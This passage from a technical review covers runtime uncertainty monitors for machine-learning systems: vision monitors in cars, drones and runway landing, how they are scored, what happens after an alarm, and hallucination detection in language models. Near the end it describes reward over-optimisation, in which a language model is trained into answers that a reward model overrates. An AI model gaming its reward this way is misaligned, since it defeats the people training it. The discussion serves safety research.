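Weiss and Tonella compared single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and Flipout, a type of Bayesian network that draws random weights for each prediction. They used handwritten digits, CIFAR-10, European traffic signs and ImageNet, and tested each network on ordinary and distorted pictures. They had only pretrained networks for ImageNet, so they could not test ensembles or Flipout on it.

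Rejecting uncertain predictions generally raised the accuracy of the accepted ones. On ordinary traffic signs with a 10 percent false-alarm target, a single network's accuracy rose from 79 to 96 percent, with 74 percent of predictions accepted. An ensemble's accuracy rose from 81 to 99 percent, with 68 percent accepted. Because the ensemble accepted fewer predictions, these figures alone don't show that it was the better monitor.

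No method won every test. Weiss and Tonella ranked 15 combinations of network type and uncertainty measure by S-score, with 1 as the best rank. Ensembles did best with the variation ratio, the share of members that don't vote for the chosen class, with an average rank of 2.83. With mutual information they averaged 7.61, behind the plain softmax score of a single network at 6.22. The best Flipout combination averaged 12.17. These rankings depend on the S-score's equal weighting of safety and coverage, so they may not hold for a car where safety matters much more than coverage.

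Their 11 guidelines include the following advice:

- Use a monitor (a "supervisor" in their terms), because it is "always effective".
- Use a deep ensemble if there is enough computing power, and otherwise dropout or a single network.
- Use the variation ratio with ensembles that have many members. With about 20, try mutual information, entropy or the average softmax score.
- Don't increase the dropout rate just to make the predictions vary more. Rates of 0.2 to 0.3 generally worked well.
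- Use Flipout only with a good understanding of the method and enough time to tune it.
- Keep evaluating and adjusting the monitor after release.

The robot computer in Sudhakar and colleagues' test was already too slow with ten networks, so twenty would be too many. The tests also provide no evidence about tigers because they included no unknown classes.

Evaluation after release is difficult because the correct labels are often unavailable during operation (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*). Engineers can count alarms but not misses, and they often use changes in the inputs or predictions as indirect signs of trouble. Ferreira and colleagues describe storing the frames a monitor flags so that people can label them for retraining. But these frames contain no misses, so engineers also need labels for a random sample of accepted frames.

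### What the car does after an alarm

The fastest response is to reject the network's output, but the car then needs another basis for its next action. If the monitor rejects the label "person" and the planning software deletes the object, the car may treat that part of the road as empty. A safer rule would keep the obstacle and discard only its label. Ferreira and colleagues also suggest using a broader class, such as "vehicle" when the network can't distinguish a car from a truck.

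A second sensor can replace or check the camera's result if it works in the same conditions and delivers its result before the car has to act. Ferreira and colleagues note that lidar, which measures distances with a laser, can check whether an object is where the network places it, but simple sensor signals can't check the object's class. They also describe switching to a simpler controller that doesn't use the suspect network. Such a controller is hard to build for a car because few simple controllers can work out the road situation without machine learning.

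Slowing down or stopping takes time and space. At a constant deceleration $a$, a car travelling at speed $v$ with a delay $d$ before braking needs a distance of

$$vd + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

A car moving at 15 metres per second stops in 15 metres if it brakes hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared. Waiting one second to combine ten frames before braking doubles the distance to 30 metres. At 30 metres per second, braking equally hard takes 60 metres and 4 seconds, while braking more gently, at 2.5 metres per second squared, takes 180 metres and 12 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues warn that emergency braking may be unsafe on a highway. Weiss and Tonella suggest turning on the warning lights and stopping slowly, which requires the car to keep steering safely until it stops.

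Handing control to a person usually takes longest, because the person has to notice the alert, understand the situation and take over. If this takes five seconds, a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres, so it needs a way to drive that distance safely and a fallback in case nobody responds. Ferreira and colleagues consider a handover hazardous when the situation requires a fast reaction. Handovers are better suited to tasks that can wait, such as sending an unclear medical image to a doctor.

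Engineers have to test the fallback too. For example, a drone that loses its navigation can stop its motors and open a parachute, but *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021) points out that it could come down on a busy road. *Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guérin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) compares the parachute with a system that searches camera images for a landing area and uses monitors to check the result. The monitored system appeared to be much safer.

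### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guérin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, measure what a monitor changes in the whole system. Let $f$ be the network, $m$ its monitor and $f^*$ a perfect network. The safety return $R^S(x)$ adds up how safe the system is from the moment it acts on input $x$ to the end of the run. The mission return $R^M(x)$ does the same for progress on its task. With $n$ labelled test pictures, the three measures are

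$$\text{safety gain} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) - R^S_f(x_i) \right)$$

$$\text{residual hazard} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( R^S_{f^*}(x_i) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x_i) \right)$$

$$\text{availability cost} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( R^M_f(x_i) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x_i) \right)$$

Safety gain is the hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is what remains, so they add up to the hazard without a monitor. Availability cost is the progress lost because of the monitor.

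The simplest scoring rule for a classifier subtracts one point from the safety score for each error the monitor accepts and one point from the mission score for each correct answer it rejects. Suppose a network gets 100 of 1,000 pictures wrong, and the monitor rejects 60 of those errors and 90 of the 900 correct answers. Averaged over all the pictures, the safety gain is 0.06, the residual hazard is 0.04 and the availability cost is 0.09. Dividing the safety gain by the network's error rate gives the share of errors caught, 60 percent. Dividing the availability cost by the network's accuracy gives the false-alarm rate, 10 percent.

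Guérin and colleagues used this rule to test two monitors on ordinary and brightened CIFAR-10 pictures. The monitor that used the classifier's own features had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore caught about 23 percent of the errors and rejected about 23 percent of the correct answers, which is no better than rejecting pictures at random. The other, based on an autoencoder, caught 57 percent of the errors but also rejected 45 percent of the correct answers.

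This scoring rule treats every error as equally harmful and every rejection as safe. To see how much that matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a car with an emergency braking system. In 53 runs with different image faults, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. A monitor stopped the car if the picture's contrast was too low or detected objects appeared too suddenly.

| Scoring rule | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
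| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In the frame-by-frame evaluation, the monitor removed about three quarters of the hazard with little downside. In the simulated drives, it prevented only about half of the accidents, four of eight, and reduced availability by 80 percent. A single false alarm stopped the car for the rest of a run. The simulation probably overstates the loss of availability, since a real car could drive on after a false alarm. But it also assumed that the car stopped instantly, so it overstates how well the monitor would prevent accidents on a road.

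A false alarm can also reduce safety. In a test of drone landings on 420 pictures, the monitor removed about 80 percent of the hazard when Guérin and colleagues scored it only on catching unsafe landing zones. When they scored the zone the drone chose, the monitor removed about a third. Rejecting a good zone can leave the drone with no safe alternative, so the monitor sometimes made the drone less safe. A risk-coverage curve doesn't include this harm, because its risk counts only errors among accepted predictions. Weiss and Tonella's claim that a monitor is "always effective" doesn't account for it either.

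## Evidence from driving and aviation

In driving or landing tasks, engineers can judge a monitor by events that matter to the people on board, such as a car leaving the road. One driving study and two aviation studies come closer to this kind of evaluation than tests on photographs of objects do. But all three used simulated or stored pictures, and none let the monitor take control of a vehicle.

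### Predicting when a simulated car will leave the road

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), Grewal, Tonella and Stocco tested whether a network's uncertainty rises in the seconds before a self-driving car leaves the road. DAVE-2, a small Nvidia network, drove the cars around tracks in the Udacity simulator at 30 miles per hour. It turns each camera image directly into driving commands, without separate software for recognising objects or planning a route. The network had been trained only on sunny drives.

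The test set contained 265 failures, recorded in earlier work. Some came from 21 laps in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, and others from 30 laps in milder rain, fog or snow. A third group came from drives in sunny weather in which the car used a deliberately flawed network.

The monitor turned uncertainty into an alarm in four steps:

1. Run each picture through all members of an ensemble, or several times through one network with dropout, and compute the variance of the steering angles.
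2. Take the highest variance in each window of about one second.
3. Fit a curve to the values from an ordinary sunny drive, and set the threshold so that only a small share of ordinary windows should exceed it.
4. Raise an alarm when a window exceeds the threshold.

For the ensembles, the best threshold allowed one false alarm in 1,000 ordinary windows, or 3.6 an hour with one-second windows. This rate relies on the fitted curve, because each of the three groups had only one ordinary drive.

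The table shows averages over the three groups. SelfOracle and ThirdEye are earlier monitors. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error, and ThirdEye uses maps of the parts of the picture that the network attends to.

| Monitor | Failures caught 1 second ahead | 2 seconds ahead | 3 seconds ahead | Share of alarms that were true | Time per picture |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
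| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% | 78% | 2.5 ms |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% | 96% | 17.7 ms |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 98% | 95% | 83% | 37% | 13.6 ms |
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% | 60% | 12.8 ms |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% | 24% | about 105 times an ensemble's |

The ensemble of five caught more failures than SelfOracle and ThirdEye and took much less time. It ran quickly because each DAVE-2 network is only about 4.7 megabytes and the test used a desktop processor with 16 virtual cores. A single copy of the much larger network in Sudhakar and colleagues' robot test took longer than any of these ensembles.

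The averages hide a weakness in extreme weather, where only 42 percent of the five-network ensemble's alarms were true. The paper's abstract credits deep ensembles with detecting most failures "without any false alarms", but in extreme weather that was true only of the ensemble of 50. The study's main summary measure, the $F_3$ score, makes such false alarms easy to overlook:

$$F_3 = \frac{10 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{9 \times \text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

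Precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of failures caught. The score gives recall more weight, so a method with a precision of 0.42 and a recall of 1 still scores about 0.88. Grewal and colleagues chose this weighting because a missed failure is usually worse than a false alarm. They also report each method at the threshold that worked best on these same drives, which inflates all the scores.

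The paper is unclear about which drives the false alarms came from. Its methods section describes counting them on ordinary sunny drives, but its results section describes measuring precision in abnormal conditions.

### Whether the warning comes early enough

At 30 miles per hour, a car covers about 13 metres a second. Braking hard, at 7.5 metres per second squared, it needs 12 metres to stop, so a warning one second ahead is just enough if the brakes respond at once. A warning three seconds ahead leaves 40 metres, enough for a gentle stop at 2.5 metres per second squared, which needs 36 metres. Neither warning gives the five seconds assumed earlier for handing control to a driver.

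The longer warning was also less reliable. Three seconds ahead, the ensemble of five still caught every failure in extreme weather but only 70 percent of those in milder weather, possibly because pictures of milder weather looked more like the sunny training data until the car began to drift.

The monitors processed recordings, so their alarms did not affect the driving. Grewal and colleagues also had to train new networks to compute the uncertainty, which means that in the drives with flawed networks, the ensemble did not measure the uncertainty of the network that was steering. It presumably reacted to the unusual views that appeared as the car drifted towards the edge of the track. This can still give a useful warning, but it is stronger evidence that uncertainty scores detect unfamiliar images than that they detect a network's own flaws.

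### Three monitors for a runway detector

The runway network that Dario and colleagues monitored is YOLOv5-n, a small object detector that draws a box around the runway. It was trained on 6,410 synthetic pictures of 22 runways, made with Google Earth Studio. The main test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 other runways. A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway or marked something that wasn't one. The test used a strict standard for a correct box, requiring the area shared by the predicted and true boxes to be at least 70 percent of the total area they covered.

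Three monitors checked each picture in turn:

1. The operational design domain (ODD) monitor compared the aircraft's position and orientation with a written set of limits. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway and tilted sideways by no more than 10 degrees.
2. The input monitor used the four simple picture measurements described earlier, such as brightness.
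3. The model-based monitor, a box monitor, checked the logits after the network had run.

The table uses two of the measures introduced with the emergency braking tests. Residual hazard is the share of all pictures with a wrong answer that was accepted, and availability cost is the share of all pictures with a correct answer that was rejected. The last three columns are calculated from the published figures.

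| Monitors | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of correct answers rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model-based | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and model-based | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
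| All three | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Using all three monitors reduced the share of pictures that led to an accepted error from about 20 percent to 10.5 percent, but the monitors also rejected correct results for 31 percent of all pictures. Most of the improvement came from accepting fewer pictures. The error rate among accepted pictures was still 17.7 percent, so the aircraft's software could rely on an accepted result only slightly more than on an unmonitored one.

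The ODD and input monitors did little better than rejecting pictures at random, which would remove equal shares of the wrong and correct answers. Only the model-based monitor rejected a clearly larger share of the wrong answers than of the correct ones. Adding the input monitor to the other two caught more errors but didn't make the accepted results any more reliable.

Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, because their combined safety gain nearly matched the sum of their separate gains. The combined gain was 0.097, and the separate gains add up to 0.127. If the three monitors caught errors independently, together they would catch 51 percent. They caught 48 percent, so they overlapped about as much as unrelated monitors would.

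The ODD monitor also enforces the limits that the safety argument depends on, and the table doesn't measure this. Some of the lost availability therefore comes from rejecting answers that the system was never meant to use.

### Fog, blur and noise

Dario and colleagues then degraded the test pictures in five ways, each at three strengths. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the ODD monitor could not detect the changes, and the team compared only the other two monitors. The table shows five of the 15 tests, with shares calculated from the published figures.

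| Change | Network's error rate | Input monitor: errors caught | Input monitor: correct answers rejected | Model-based monitor: errors caught | Model-based monitor: correct answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brightness, mild | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Fog, strong | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Noise, mild | 32% | 100% | nearly 100% | 12% | 17% |
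| Noise, strong | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In several tests the input monitor caught nearly all errors because it rejected nearly every picture, and in five of the 15 tests it rejected all of them. Rejecting everything is a good response to strong noise, where the network was wrong 82 percent of the time, but in strong fog the network was still right on 71 percent of the pictures. The monitor missed most of the pictures with medium frosted blur, and on these pictures it rejected a larger share of the correct answers than of the errors.

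Dario and colleagues consider frequent rejection acceptable here because such conditions are relatively rare. How acceptable it is depends on whether the aircraft has another way to land. Their written ODD also requires clear daylight and no fog or rain, so a monitor that rejects inputs in fog is working as designed.

The model-based monitor did worst in strong noise, rejecting 46 percent of the correct answers and only 6 percent of the errors. Dario and colleagues explain that this kind of monitor depends on the network it checks, so whatever disturbs the network also disturbs the monitor. Another possible reason is that the monitor examines the logits of each detected runway, so it may have nothing to examine if noise makes the network miss the runway altogether.

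These results support their suggestion to use the input monitor first to remove clearly abnormal pictures, then the model-based monitor on the rest. They still conclude that availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical use.

### An integrity check from satellite navigation

Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System*, check whether a network's answers are geometrically possible. Their network locates the four corners of a runway in an image and predicts a standard deviation for each corner coordinate. A separate calculation uses the corners to find the aircraft's position and orientation.

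The check comes from satellite navigation, where it is called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM). A receiver that picks up more satellites than it needs can test whether all the measured distances fit a single position. If they don't, at least one measurement is probably faulty. The runway version works in the same way:

1. The network predicts the picture coordinates of the four corners and a standard deviation for each coordinate.
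2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that best fit these predictions and the runway's known dimensions, giving less weight to uncertain coordinates.
3. It calculates where the corners should appear in the picture from that position.
4. It subtracts these calculated coordinates from the predicted ones. The differences are called residuals.
5. It divides each residual by its predicted standard deviation, squares the results and adds them up:

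$$T = \sum_{k} \left( \frac{r_k}{\sigma_k} \right)^2$$

6. If $T$ is above a threshold, it rejects the whole set of predictions.

Four corners have eight coordinates, and the aircraft's position and orientation take six numbers to describe. That leaves two spare pieces of information for the check. If the network's errors are independent and follow its predicted normal distributions, $T$ then has a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, and the false-alarm rate for a threshold $t$ is

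$$P(T > t) = e^{-t/2}$$

A threshold of 5.99 gives a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, and 13.8 gives 0.1 percent. (The paper's printed algorithm has the accept and reject decisions the wrong way round, but the text makes clear that a large value means rejection.)

In a simpler case that also has two spare pieces of information, three instruments measure the same distance as 996, 1,000 and 1,004 metres, each with a standard deviation of 4 metres. The best estimate is 1,000 metres, and $T$ is (16 + 0 + 16)/16 = 2, so the measurements pass. If the first reading is 184 metres too long, at 1,180 metres, the best estimate moves to 1,061 metres, which fits none of the readings, and $T$ rises to about 1,321, far above either threshold.

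If all three readings are 184 metres too long, they still agree, so $T$ is 2 again and the fault goes unnoticed. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, where the check gets weaker as the errors in the corners become more correlated. A network that located the corners of a parallel runway of the same size could pass the check perfectly. An ensemble has a similar weakness when its members share a mistake.

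### Why calibration matters to the check

$T$ depends on the predicted standard deviations. In the example with three instruments, halving them from 4 to 2 metres raises $T$ from 2 to 8, enough for a false alarm at the 5 percent threshold. Doubling them to 8 metres lowers $T$ to 0.5, which makes real faults harder to detect. Valentin and colleagues write that they prefer slight underconfidence because it keeps the check more sensitive to faults, but according to their explanation elsewhere in the paper, underconfidence makes it less sensitive.

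Their network was slightly overconfident, and they suggest that engineers may need to widen its standard deviations by about 20 percent for safety-critical use. If all the deviations were too small by that factor, $T$ would be about 1.44 times too large. A threshold meant to give 5 percent false alarms would then give about 12 percent, and one meant to give 0.1 percent would give about 0.8 percent. An error that looks minor on a calibration curve can therefore multiply the false-alarm rate at a strict threshold.

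Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 training pictures and 1,261 validation pictures from the same collection of runway pictures as Dario and colleagues. Their best version had an average error of half a pixel in a picture 224 pixels wide. All versions processed 30 to 60 pictures a second on an ordinary laptop. But they had cropped each picture around the runway in advance, so they did not test whether the system could find the runway.

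To test the check, they simulated one fault, in which the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. The values of $T$ with this fault were clearly separate from the normal values. But they report no detection or false-alarm rates, and a single large fault doesn't show how well the check would catch an error of 20 metres.

This approach is useful because it relies on a fact from outside the network, the shape of the runway. The check may catch a confident error about an unfamiliar picture without having to recognise the picture as unfamiliar. It is harder to apply to a car's view of a street, because nobody can supply the exact dimensions of an unexpected object, such as a tiger, in advance.

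### From stored pictures to operation

The test collection for the runway experiment included real landing footage, but Dario and colleagues left it out because their network had learned only from synthetic pictures. Their ODD monitor also used the position and orientation recorded with each picture, whereas an aircraft would have to rely on imperfect sensors. Valentin and colleagues call for further studies on real pictures, and Grewal and colleagues plan tests with physical vehicles. Until researchers run such tests, the false-alarm rates from these studies are poor predictions of what a pilot or driver would experience.

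The US investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, mentioned at the start, concerns nine crashes on public roads and whether the system warns drivers of poor visibility in time. Such cases show why a late warning can be as dangerous as none, but they don't show how often the warning function works. The same nine crashes could result from nine late warnings in ten dangerous situations or in 10,000. Investigators would also need to know how often drivers met poor visibility and how often a timely warning helped them avoid a crash.

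Companies could collect some of this evidence by running a monitor in ordinary vehicles and recording its alarms without alerting the driver. This would measure false alarms, but misses would still be hard to count.

### What aviation guidance and road standards cover

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) set out its guidance for machine learning in a concept paper. The current version, Issue 02, dates from March 2024 and covers Level 1 AI, which assists people, and Level 2 AI, which works together with people. Dario and colleagues cite the paper as one of the official texts that call for out-of-distribution (OOD) monitoring.

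EASA had earlier studied these problems with Daedalean, a company that develops vision systems for aircraft. Their joint report, *CoDANN II*, has sections on OOD data and on estimating and validating uncertainty. It also examines runtime monitoring for a network that detects other aircraft.

EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. It published the first proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA describes the proposal as a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the public had three months to comment. A second proposal, planned for 2026, is meant to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes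 its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* outlines a plan to 2027 that includes a third issue of the concept paper.

ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF) of road vehicles. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, such as when a working camera and network label a tiger as a person. Grewal and colleagues use the standard's distinction between unknown conditions outside the car, such as unusual weather, and weaknesses inside it, such as a badly trained network. Their recordings include both.

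ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with the safety of AI in road vehicles. It builds on ISO 21448 and on ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", a document that ISO can issue before there is enough agreement for a full standard.

### The monitor's place in a safety case

A safety case needs more specific claims about a monitor than that it is present. Hodge and colleagues recommend starting with the hazards of the whole system, working out how each machine-learning component could contribute to them, and giving each component its own safety requirements. Engineers cannot test a requirement that an OOD detector be "robust", so the requirements should be measurable, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a stated detection rate.

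Proving that a monitor meets such a requirement can take more failures than researchers have. To show with 95 percent confidence that it catches at least 99 percent of failures, engineers would need 299 independent failures without a single miss, because

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.05$$

In a test by Grewal and colleagues, the ensemble of five networks detected all 265 failures one second ahead. Even if the failures were independent, this would only support a claim that the ensemble detects at least about 98.9 percent of failures. Many came from the same few drives, so the evidence is weaker than that, and it applies only to one simulator.

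Hodge and colleagues doubt that ensembles and dropout are enough for most safety-critical uses during operation, though they accept these methods for checking a network before release and for systems with low safety requirements. Grewal and colleagues think uncertainty estimates are a viable basis for fail-safe mechanisms in cars. The two groups differ partly in the standard of proof they apply, since an ensemble can give useful early warnings in a simulator without providing the guarantees that a safety case may need. Hodge and colleagues support their view with earlier work rather than a new experiment, so their argument doesn't rule out ensembles as one of several protections.

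Detectors must also be fast. Grewal and colleagues give average times per image, but a car needs every alarm to arrive in time, even when its computer is busiest. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers on OOD detection report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

They also want monitoring to cover the sensors, data flow and processing delays, as well as the network's inputs and outputs. Some changes are sudden, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works. Others are slow, such as plants growing around a farm robot, and may be visible only in data collected over weeks. A monitor that checks each picture separately could miss these slow changes because no single picture looks unusual.

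The safety case must also specify what people do after an alarm. Hodge and colleagues call this the update strategy. It covers the immediate response, an assessment of what the alarm means for the system, and the steps to fix the problem. If the cause is a lasting change, such as a new road layout, engineers may have to retrain both the network and its monitor. They would then have to revise the safety case, because the old test results are from a network no longer in use.

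## Language models and robot policies

A language model outputs text, and a robot policy (the network that controls a robot's movements) outputs a series of actions. Neither output comes with a single softmax score that a monitor could compare with a threshold.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a softmax over all the tokens in its vocabulary, and the program draws one of them. The log-probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the sum over its tokens:

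$$\log P(s \mid x) = \sum_i \log P(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

where $s_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before token $i$. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give the answer a probability of only 0.12, so long answers look more doubtful than short ones. Researchers often average the log-probabilities instead of adding them, which brings the figure back to 0.9.

Averaging doesn't remove the uncertainty about wording. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris" are the same answer, but a model splits the probability among them. It can therefore give each phrasing a low probability even if it would give the same answer every time.

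Checking whether an input is familiar is also harder for a large language model, because its training text covers much of the web and outsiders rarely know exactly what it contains. The wording of a question doesn't reliably show whether the fact it asks for was in that text, since an unusually worded question can ask for a fact that occurred thousands of times and an ordinary one can ask for a fact that never occurred.

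### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of wordings. They want to detect confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, so that another random draw could give a different one. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model. They used ten.
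2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each follows from the other in the context of the question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to one, and compute the entropy over the groups.

$$\text{SE}(x) = -\sum_c P(c \mid x) \log P(c \mid x)$$

Here $c$ runs over the groups. If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace $P(c \mid x)$. This simpler version performed about as well.

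One of their examples asks for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The correct answer is a variant of the KRAS protein named G12C, but a model sometimes answered G12D. Suppose that ten answers, all worded differently, name G12C six times, G12D three times and a third variant once. The semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \log_2 0.6 + 0.3 \log_2 0.3 + 0.1 \log_2 0.1) = 1.30 \text{ bits}$$

The table compares this with other possible results. The last column treats every wording as a separate answer.

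| Ten differently worded answers | Group sizes | Semantic entropy (bits) | Entropy over wordings (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All name the correct variant | 10 | 0 | 3.32 |
| Three variants | 6, 3, 1 | 1.30 | 3.32 |
| Ten different variants | 1 each | 3.32 | 3.32 |
| All name the same wrong variant | 10 | 0 | 3.32 |

When a language model answers the same question ten times, the entropy over wordings can't distinguish answers that agree in meaning from answers that disagree, or right answers from wrong ones. Semantic entropy separates agreement from disagreement, but it is zero both when all ten answers are right and when all ten repeat the same error.

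Farquhar and colleagues tested six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five sets of questions, covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, web searches and school mathematics. They withheld the background passages that come with some of the questions, because the models made too few mistakes when given the passages. For each question they graded one answer, drawn with little randomness, and checked whether the entropy of ten other answers predicted an error in it.

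Averaged over the 30 combinations, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on token probabilities alone. Here AUROC measures how well a score detects errors, not unfamiliar questions. A classifier trained on the model's internal features to predict errors reached 0.687, and it did worse when the test questions came from a different set than its training questions. P(True), a method that shows the model its sampled answers and asks whether the most probable one is true, reached 0.698. P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so it may trail semantic entropy by less in today's much larger models.

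For longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Claims with high average entropy were more likely to be false. This method worked better overall than a version of P(True) or asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true, although P(True) did slightly better once the system rejected the most doubtful 20 percent of claims.

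The method can also group answers wrongly. A model asked when a television service had launched answered "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others. The method put these in separate groups and raised a false alarm. A question with several correct answers, such as a request to name a European capital, would also produce high entropy, even if the model knew the answers. Farquhar and colleagues do not try to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

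### Errors that every sample repeats

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that semantic entropy can't detect an error the model makes every time, such as a misconception learned from the training text. Average results can hide this weakness if most of the errors in a test are arbitrary.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tests semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Average semantic entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for correct ones, and it separated the two with an AUROC of only 0.58. The test drew five samples per question, with less randomness than Farquhar and colleagues used. Lower randomness makes the samples more alike, which may have weakened the method somewhat.

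Classifiers trained on the model's internal features reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same questions. They need labelled examples of right and wrong answers, and they can lose accuracy on new kinds of question, as the earlier tests showed. Such a classifier might work better for monitoring a narrow task with many labelled answers, while semantic entropy is easier to apply to questions that nobody anticipated.

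Two other scores might catch some repeated errors. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a model can give low probabilities to an answer's tokens even when every sample agrees with it. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes Semantic Energy, a 2025 method that replaces the group probabilities with a score computed from the logits. Like the energy score for pictures, it uses information that softmax discards. Both scores depend on the model responding more weakly to errors than to correct answers, but a misconception that appears thousands of times in the training text may produce as strong a response as a fact.

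The computation required is another obstacle, since generating ten extra answers takes about ten times as much as generating one. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reduces the computation with a Bayesian estimate of the entropy. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trains a simple linear model to estimate semantic entropy from the language model's internal features, without repeated sampling.

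*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) questions whether the extra samples are needed. Its score combines the average and the highest token entropy in a single answer. Across eight sets of questions and ten models, the score's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that use many samples, though this doesn't prove that they perform equally well. The finding suggests that the weak result for token probabilities in 2024 came partly from how researchers combined them.

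### Ensembles of adapters

Sampling one model ten times shows how varied its answers are, but finding out whether another model trained on the same data would answer differently takes an ensemble. A language model with 70 billion weights needs 140 gigabytes of memory at two bytes per weight, so an ensemble of five needs 700 gigabytes. Few organisations could afford to train such a model from scratch five times.

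Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, start from one trained model and give each ensemble member only a small addition of its own. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a layer's weights $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two narrow tables:

$$W_m = W + B_m A_m$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W$ has about 16.8 million weights. If $B_m$ has 8 columns and $A_m$ has 8 rows, together they have 65,536 weights, about 0.4 percent as many as $W$. Training changes only these small tables, starting from different random values for each member. BatchEnsemble also shares one table of weights among its members, but it multiplies the shared weights, whereas LoRA adds to them.

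The adapter ensembles consistently improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates over a single fine-tuned model. They mostly save memory and training time, since every member still has to process the text. *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles* (2024) applies the same idea to Mistral-7B on three sets of multiple-choice questions and uses the members' entropy to judge how hard each subject is for the model. These results come from small models from 2023 or earlier giving short answers, so they are weak evidence about current models that write long texts.

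The ensemble members also have nearly everything in common, because all the adapters build on the same original weights. If the original model learned a false claim, fine-tuning on a different subject is unlikely to make them disagree about it. Low disagreement therefore means either that the fine-tuning data determined the answer or that the members inherited it from the original model, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases.

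### Ensembles of reward models

Companies train language models partly with a reward model, a network that learns from people's comparisons of answers and then scores new ones. Training the language model to raise this score improves its answers at first. With further training, the score keeps rising but the answers get worse, because the language model increasingly gives answers that the reward model overrates. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

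*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tests whether disagreement among several reward models can prevent it. A separate "gold" reward model stood in for human judgement. The study compared three ways of combining the scores $R_1, \dots, R_k$ of the ensemble's members: their average, their minimum, and their average minus a penalty for disagreement,

$$\bar{R} - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} (R_i - \bar{R})^2$$

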